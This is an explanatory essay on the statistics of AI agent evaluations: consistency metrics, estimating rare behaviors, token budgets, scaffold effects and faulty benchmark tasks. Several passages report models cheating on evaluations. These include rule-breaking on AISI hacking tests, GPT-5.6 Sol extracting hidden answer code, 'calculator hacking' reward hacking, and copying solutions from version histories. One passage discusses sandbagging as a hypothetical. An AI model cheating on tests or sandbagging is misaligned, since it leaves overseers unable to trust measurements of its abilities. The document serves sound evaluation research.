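*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that systems that keep memories or act on the outside world also need tests of recoverability (roughly, how well they recover from failure) and governability (roughly, how well people can control them).

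Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Unlike pass^5, this measure gives an agent that always fails a perfect score. It also tends to be too high with so few runs. If C is the score with unlimited runs, the average score from five runs is C + (1 − C)/5, so a task with a 50% success rate scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. On average, this shrinks the differences between models by a fifth but doesn't change their order.

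Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates, but the consistency of their results improved little. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order.

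Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs vary more. Part of the difference could come from the metric, since a weak model that fails the same tasks every time scores as consistent. The researchers give this explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

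The study also tested whether agents could tell when they had failed, which would help users who have no other way to check the result. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could separate them to some extent. The study compared ratings across different tasks, so it doesn't show directly whether an agent could pick the best of several attempts at the same task.

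The evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and includes only 26 airline tasks. The choice and weighting of the metrics also affect the overall score. *New Paper*, an essay about the early edition by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledges that slower progress in reliability isn't necessarily slow. Extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. The researchers doubt the trend will continue that way, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

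They also consider the objection that consistency will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. They say agents that work unsupervised in high-stakes settings need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate. An agent that handles 1,000 independent requests has a 37% chance of making no mistakes if it is 99.9% accurate, and a 99% chance if it is 99.999% accurate.

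## How many runs does it take to measure something rare?

If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 uses, an evaluator needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 10 million to estimate its rate to within 20%. Few evaluations come near that size. Researchers have therefore developed methods for studying rare behavior with far fewer runs, but these rely on assumptions that plain counting doesn't need.

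### Once in 100,000 uses

A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 runs will appear an average of 0.01 times in a thousand runs, so about 99% of evaluations of that size will miss it. If people then use the model ten million times a day, the behavior will occur about 100 times a day.

For a rare behavior, the precision of an estimate depends on how many occurrences the evaluator sees. The standard error divided by the rate p is approximately 1/√(np), where np is the average number of occurrences in n runs. The table applies this formula to a rate of one in 100,000.

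| Runs | Average number of occurrences | Chance of seeing none | Standard error as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1,000% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 10 million | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

These figures assume that the scorer makes no mistakes. A scorer that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would make this behavior look eleven times as common as it is, and more runs would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

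### 475 runs and a rate near 10%

Simple counting works well for moderately rare behaviors, provided the evaluator knows how the runs are grouped. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports how often five models tried to break the rules of the institute's hacking tests. The rates were 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* also gives 475 runs for each model.

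If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would be 11% to 17%. The 6.3-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about 3.1 standard errors, which would be strong evidence that the difference is real.

But the runs probably weren't independent. AISI doesn't state how many tasks they cover, though it has typically made five runs per task in hacking tests of recent models, including the 71 challenges that McFadyen and colleagues analyzed. At that rate, 475 runs would cover 95 tasks, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

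Some tasks may tempt models to break the rules much more than others, so the runs of each task have to be treated as a cluster. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. With K runs per task, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

$$1+(K-1)\rho$$

The table applies this to 95 tasks with five runs each. The last column assumes that both models attempted the same tasks and that their rule-breaking rates on those tasks had a correlation of 0.5.

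| Share of variance between tasks (ρ) | 95% interval for GPT-5.4 | Difference in standard errors, unpaired | Difference in standard errors, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% to 17% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 10% to 18% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 9% to 20% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 7% to 21% | 1.4 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview also had the highest and lowest rates of the five models. Five models make ten pairs, and the widest of the ten gaps will often look large by chance. A simple correction for this raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.8. The difference exceeds that threshold if the runs were independent, but not in any of the other cases in the table.

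These calculations concern hacking tasks in general. If the claim is only about the tasks AISI used, the gap is at least 3.1 standard errors. AISI could calculate the proper interval for the general claim with the hierarchical bootstrap it uses for time horizons.

The rates are lower bounds, because AISI used a language model to search the records for rule-breaking and that model may have missed some attempts. If it missed more for one tested model than for another, the comparison between them would contain an error that the intervals don't account for.

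### Forecasting the worst query

A thousand queries can all get safe answers and still differ in how likely they are to produce a harmful one. One may have a 1% chance and another a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the behavior being studied its elicitation probability, and uses the differences between queries to forecast what will happen with many more of them.

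The method first measures the elicitation probability p of each test query. It then converts p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, shows that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is close to a straight line:

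$$\ln \Pr(\text{score}>\psi) \approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. Converting that score back to a probability, pₙ, gives

$$-\ln p_n \approx e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Because a is negative, the right side shrinks as n grows, so the worst query becomes more dangerous. (An intermediate formula in the paper has the wrong sign for b, which this version corrects.)

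Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

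Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the value for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

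Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

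Sometimes the aggregate risk across many queries matters more than the risk from the worst one. If a million people each send a query with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, about ten will get the harmful answer, although no single query is especially risky. Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

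In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. Harmful instructions can take many forms, so a more realistic test has to sample answers and check them. They did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Their forecasts for the worst query were much more accurate in this test, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but it required more than a million answers.

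The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. If attackers discover a new kind of query after release, the ten highest test scores provide no information about it. Even if the distribution stays the same, ten scores is a small sample, and the straight line may not begin until further out in the tail. Jones and colleagues suggest that the forecasts could extend to billions of queries, but that is thousands of times beyond the range they tested.

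### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling makes it cheaper to measure a small probability for a single query. The evaluator draws outputs from a second model, the proposal, which produces the behavior often. Each output then gets a weight to correct for the change of model. If h(x) is 1 for an output x that shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k outputs is

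$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where p_target(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original model and the proposal.

Suppose only one sentence counts as harmful, and it has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the proposal. In 500 draws from the proposal, it will appear about 100 times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 0.0001. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Plain counting would need about 1.25 million runs for the same precision.

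In practice, the reduction in runs is much smaller, because a model can express the same harmful content in many ways and the proposal won't make them all common. Suppose there are two harmful sentences. The first has a probability of 0.00002 under the original model and 0.199 under the proposal, and the second has 0.00008 and 0.001. Their total probability under the original model is still 0.0001, but in 61% of studies with 500 draws the second sentence never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. If the second sentence appears once, the estimate rises to about 0.00018. The estimate is correct on average but usually too low, and an evaluator who sees a hundred occurrences of the first sentence has no obvious sign of the problem.

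Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the proposal distribution by altering the original model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. To keep the importance weights from varying too widely, they can blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

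Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five small open-weight models and 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting and gave similar estimates. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough for importance sampling to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. With 500 plain samples, an evaluator would have only about a 5% chance of seeing such an event.

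The evidence is weaker for rarer events because the reference figures come from only 10,000 plain samples per request. If the true probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 samples contains one, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers from the main comparison. One of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by any feasible amount of counting.

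The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It relies on a language model to judge which outputs are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

Another approach is to change the queries instead of the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a procedure that uses a few runs to find which inputs tend to cause errors, samples more of those inputs, and then reweights the results. Models that were all more than 99.9% accurate differed by a factor of up to 2.4 in their estimated failure rates. The procedure works because the models' failures were concentrated in particular kinds of input, and it would not help if failures were scattered at random.

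### Rare behavior through an interface

Outside evaluators usually can't alter a closed model or read the probabilities of its outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones.

The method was applied to extremely long answers, which waste computing power. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. It then makes small changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the answer is still longer than the shortest one kept, until it has 1,000 samples again. It keeps the 100 with the longest answers and repeats the process until it reaches the target length. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

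With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of the samples reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, since each new round reuses 100 samples. If the samples in each round were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and plain counting would need about 100,000 prompts to be as precise. The real error is larger because many samples are variations of the same prompts.

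GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts, and it took 1,900 prompts to estimate that rate. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 200 prompts, which applies only when at least 10% of the first prompts produce the behavior.

RareTrap needs a behavior that comes in degrees, such as answer length. It doesn't work for whether a model reveals a password, because there are no intermediate results to guide the search. The method can also miss behavior that a few unusual prompts trigger suddenly, since it explores variations of prompts that already give fairly extreme results. On four test cases, its average estimates agreed with plain counting, but Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

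*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar series of steps to the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. This requires access to the model's internals, and the estimate is unbiased only if the statistical description of the model's normal activity is accurate.

A larger problem with RareTrap is that its probabilities apply to prompts that don't resemble ordinary requests. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that a random procedure picks from the vocabulary of a small language model. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts, which may account for part of the difference between Claude and GPT-5.4. Changing the small model can also change the estimates greatly. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated rate of very long answers was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues say that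 their probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and are "not estimates of deployment prevalence".

### When real use differs from the test

Even ordinary differences in wording can affect an estimate more than statistical error does. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one query may therefore not hold when people ask the same thing in other words.

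Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. But they split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request must have had rewordings in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict risk for other wordings of the same requests, which is easier than predicting it for new requests.

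Developers can reduce the problem by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write it instead. OpenAI uses the rate of misbehavior in these replies to predict the rate after release. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

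This method still counts occurrences directly, so it has the same difficulty with rare events. For new kinds of misbehavior, OpenAI set its detection threshold at about 3 in 100,000, the rate the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 uses is below that threshold.

OpenAI could compare the forecasts with what happened after release. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how training rewards a model) that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

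Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors to the simulation, not to changes in what people asked. When they had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies to real conversations, the rate of misbehavior still differed from the rate in actual use, partly because the simulation can't fully reproduce tools that depend on outside information. Without this problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for ordinary chat over a few months, but the data excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files. The result also provides little evidence about attackers who change their approach in response to a new model.

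Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation's forecasts were more accurate for 11 than assuming the previous model's rate would not change, and they had no advantage on average. They did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and were more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases. Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, also gave useful but weaker forecasts.

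## Does the finding survive a change of budget, scaffold or scoring?

More runs narrow the interval around a model's success rate in one setup, but they can't correct a misleading setup. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who gave Claude Mythos Preview 10 million tokens per run could see it fail all 1,000 runs and calculate an upper limit of 0.3% on its success rate. That limit would be correct for that budget, but the model finished the attack in three of ten runs when it had a larger one.

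### When the tokens run out

Evaluators cap the tokens in a run to control costs. Until late 2025 the cap rarely mattered, because most models stopped making progress before they reached it. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* showed that this had changed, at least for hacking. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each reran some of their private tasks with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after more than 10 million tokens.

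Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and at that rate the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. The average run at AISI's 50-million limit cost about $10. If costs rose in proportion, the larger run would cost about $250.

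McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to 12 models and seven benchmarks and found that hacking isn't typical. The table shows the average gain on five of these benchmarks from raising the budget above the highest limit published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical limit | Larger limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics, 12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
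| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

AISI also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that gain comes below the highest published limits, so it is consistent with the table. But some published evaluations stop at about 900,000 tokens on TerminalBench or about 500,000 on SWE-Bench Pro, and so miss the gain.

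A run that hits its cap isn't an ordinary failure. Statisticians call it a censored observation, like a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 9 million tokens, and the other seven hit the cap. The evaluator knows only that each of those seven would have needed more than 10 million, if it could have succeeded at all. Let F(t) be the probability of success within t tokens and f(t) its density. The likelihood of the data is then

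$$L = f(2)\,f(5)\,f(9)\,\bigl(1-F(10)\bigr)^7$$

If the chance of success per token is constant, its best estimate is the number of successes divided by the total tokens used, or 3 per 86 million. The success rate within 30 million tokens would then be about 65%. But no run went past 10 million, so the data can't show whether the chance stays constant after that. Without assuming that it does, the evaluator can report 30% as the estimate for 10 million tokens and treat it as a lower bound for larger budgets.

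It also helps to record why each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run early if the model kept submitting nearly the same answer. When the models were told after each submission whether it was correct, about 39% of the unsuccessful runs on TerminalBench used up their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The others were stopped for repeating an answer, and more tokens alone probably wouldn't have helped them much.

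Token caps affect long tasks most. AISI compared the number of tokens models needed with the time people take, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of its own. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Time horizons therefore depend heavily on the token budget. For the best models, AISI's 80% horizon on hacking tasks (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

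Even the measured speed of progress depends on the token budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

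### Ten runs of 10 million tokens or one of 100 million

An evaluator with 100 million tokens for one task could make ten short runs or one long one. Which is more likely to produce a success depends on how the model solves the task. The table compares the two options in three hypothetical cases.

| How the model succeeds | At least one success in ten runs of 10 million | Success in one run of 100 million |
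|---|---|---|
| The chance is the same for every token, with one success per 40 million on average | 92% | 92% |
| The task takes about 40 million tokens of work, and two thirds of runs need between 25 and 63 million | 1% | 98% |
| In 30% of runs the model starts well and finishes within 10 million, and in the rest it never recovers | 97% | 30% |

Long agent tasks seem closest to the second case. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) studied two agent evaluations and found that the number of tokens needed for a given task varies fairly little between runs on a logarithmic scale. A run that stops well short of that number almost never succeeds, and repeating it doesn't help.

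McFadyen and colleagues used real benchmarks to compare spending a token budget on one long run with splitting it across several shorter ones. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens into ten runs raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or 2 to 3 million per run. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten runs than with one, though 12 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

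As the token budget grows, a single long run eventually gains less from extra tokens than independent restarts do. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures improvement in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, for four agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Independent restarts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many attempts beats the best of the original number ten times out of eleven, and those ten-to-one odds correspond to 400 points. Single long runs gained faster than this at first and slower later. The budget at which they became slower varied with the agent and the task, so an evaluator has to look for it each time.

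*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports less promising results for both options. Across ten models, performance plateaued as runs got longer, and parallel runs helped less than they could have because the models were bad at recognizing which of their attempts was right. The study left out methods that summarize older parts of the conversation to save space. AISI used one, which may be why its models benefited from more tokens.

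Ten runs capped at 10 million tokens give a rough success rate at that budget but none at 100 million. One run of 100 million tokens gives a single result at that budget, and if it fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 95%. The long run also shows whether the model would have succeeded at any smaller cap, provided the model doesn't adjust its work to the budget. It therefore makes sense to start with a few long runs to find out how many tokens successes take, then repeat runs at that length.

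### How far the scaffold moves a score

In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, changing the scaffold moved Devstral-2's score by almost 29 points, while scores on repeated passes typically differed from their average by one or two points. Other evidence suggests that scaffold effects this large are unusual, but that changing the scaffold often shifts scores more than chance variation between runs does.

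*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard that use the same model with different scaffolds. The median range in scores was 15.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for five pairings of model and scaffold that appeared more than once. Both numbers also reflect other differences between entries, because teams put in different amounts of effort, tune scaffolds for particular models, and can change a scaffold between submissions. One pairing solved 198 of the 500 tasks in one submission and 314 in another.

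A controlled experiment avoids these problems but needs enough runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models attempted 15 customer-service tasks once with each of four scaffolds. One model's success rate varied by 27 points across the scaffolds, but rerunning one setup moved the score by 13 points, from 73% to 87%. The range of four scores is on average about 1.8 times the gap between two, so run-to-run variation of that size would produce a range of about 24 points even if the scaffold had no effect. The same scaffold came last for all three models, which is better evidence of a scaffold effect because it would happen by chance only about 6% of the time.

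Changing the scaffold can have a small effect on average but a large one for a particular model and benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzes 60,112 results from safety tests. The scaffold by itself accounted for only about 0.5% of the variance, and its interaction with the benchmark for 1.5%. Yet for one DeepSeek model, changing the scaffold moved the score on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 points.

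Rankings may survive a change of scaffold better than scores do. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that rankings stay roughly the same, and argues that it is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. That seems right when the gap between models is large and the scaffolds are general-purpose. It is less reassuring when a developer has trained a model with one scaffold, as with DeepSWE-preview.

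The wording of a request can matter as much as the scaffold, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimate depended on how METR counted cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

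| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the interval around the lowest is eight times its lower end.

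More runs would narrow the intervals, but the three estimates would still differ because each measures a different quantity. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in four runs, cheating in four and failing honestly in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the evaluator discards those runs. A thousand runs with the same proportions would give the same three rates, with much smaller standard errors.

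None of the three rates shows what the model would have done if it hadn't been able to cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would never have succeeded honestly in those runs, so it gives a lower bound if the evaluator has caught all the cheating. Discarding those runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the runs where it didn't cheat. But cheating may be more common on tasks the model finds hard, and discarding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR could learn more by repairing the tasks and running them again. It also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might change the result. In the 584-run study of flight-delay programs, the seven highest-scoring runs broke the rules, so the researchers also had to decide what to count before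 they could name a best result.

### Tasks that reject correct answers

Some tasks can't be passed just by following their descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those 82, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task was to add a feature to a code-checking tool, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution with any other function name would fail.

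If a model fails all 64 runs of such a task, the evaluator can calculate that the model's chance of passing is below 4.6%. That limit is correct for the chance of guessing what the tests require, but it doesn't show whether the model can write the feature.

Tasks that a strong model repeatedly fails are still worth checking for faults, and OpenAI used o3's results this way. An unexpected success can also point to a problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered an unstated requirement from the software's published release notes. OpenAI concluded that frontier models had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

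OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Further checks by AI agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 of them were broken, while experienced engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

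Most of the faults are overly strict tests or unclear descriptions, which make correct work fail, but the engineers labeled 9.4% of the tasks as having tests too weak to catch incomplete work. A model that passed all of those tasks and every sound one, but no others, would score about 75%. The best reported pass rate was 80.3%, so some models must have passed tasks with strict tests or unclear descriptions, perhaps by guessing well or by having seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

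Faulty tasks may also help explain why larger budgets did so little on SWE-Bench Pro. Extra tokens don't help much if the model has to guess a name that appears only in a hidden test.

### Why repeated failure doesn't prove inability

Repeated failures put an upper bound on a model's success rate only for the setup that was tested. To show that a model can't do something, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, scaffold and budget. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the search for a setup that brings out a model's full ability.

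Poor elicitation can hide a model's capability. On one family of tasks in *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of judgments about scientific ideas, accuracy rose from close to zero when models answered directly to about two thirds when they could use tools to search a fixed collection of evidence. Feedback can also matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to the same question. The extra submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 when models learned whether each answer was right. That feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit works, but less so for someone asking an open question. McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

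A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did so every time it recognized a test of dangerous abilities, even a thousand runs would give a misleadingly low upper limit. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, which a model would have to do to sandbag selectively. But the model's cheating tended to raise its score, so this isn't evidence of sandbagging.

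Reading the transcripts of failed runs can reveal many ordinary causes of failure. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't show how a model reached its result. A refusal, a crashed tool and an exhausted budget all score zero, but each calls for a different change to the setup. Deliberate failure is harder to spot, because a capable model could make it look like an honest mistake.

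### Varying the setup and repeating the runs

An evaluator can score recorded runs again under another rule and use long runs to get the results for smaller budgets. Testing other scaffolds and prompts requires new runs, and the evaluator should repeat each combination at least twice. With only one pass per setup, a difference between two setups could be due to the setup or to luck.

The simplest design makes K passes over the same tasks with each of several setups. The variance between passes with the same setup, V_pass, measures luck. The averages for the setups differ partly because of the setups and partly because of the luck that remains after K passes, so

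$$V_{\text{setup}} = \operatorname{Var}(\text{setup averages}) - \frac{V_{\text{pass}}}{K}$$

Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, ran Qwen3-32B at its suggested temperature for ten passes with each of two scaffolds. The scores averaged 16.4% with one scaffold and 23.9% with the other, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.4 points. The variance of the two averages is 28.1 and V_pass is 1.2. Each average covers ten passes, so V_setup is 28.1 − 1.2/10, or about 28. The standard deviation is therefore about 5.3 points between scaffolds and 1.1 points between passes with the same scaffold. An estimate from two scaffolds is very rough, but it is enough to show that the next runs should test more scaffolds rather than repeat these two.

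If those values were right and the evaluator could draw scaffolds at random from those in common use, 20 passes would give these standard errors for the average across all such scaffolds.

| Scaffolds | Passes with each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5.3 points |
| 2 | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 4 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 1 | 1.2 points |

Twenty scaffolds would take a lot of work to set up, and with one pass each the evaluator couldn't separate the variance between scaffolds from the variance between passes on the same scaffold. Five scaffolds with four passes each is a more practical compromise.

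Comparing models requires another term, because a scaffold may help one model more than another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure how well a leaderboard ranks models with a number between 0 and 1. It is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would have on average over all similar tasks and scaffolds. With n tasks and m scaffolds, it equals

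$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model×task}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{m} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{nm}}$$

A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change the ranking, so its effect doesn't appear in the formula. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except the one for how well particular models suit particular scaffolds.

That term is often large. Across nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairings of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each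 benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Few combinations of task, model and scaffold had repeat runs, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate luck from real effects of particular combinations.

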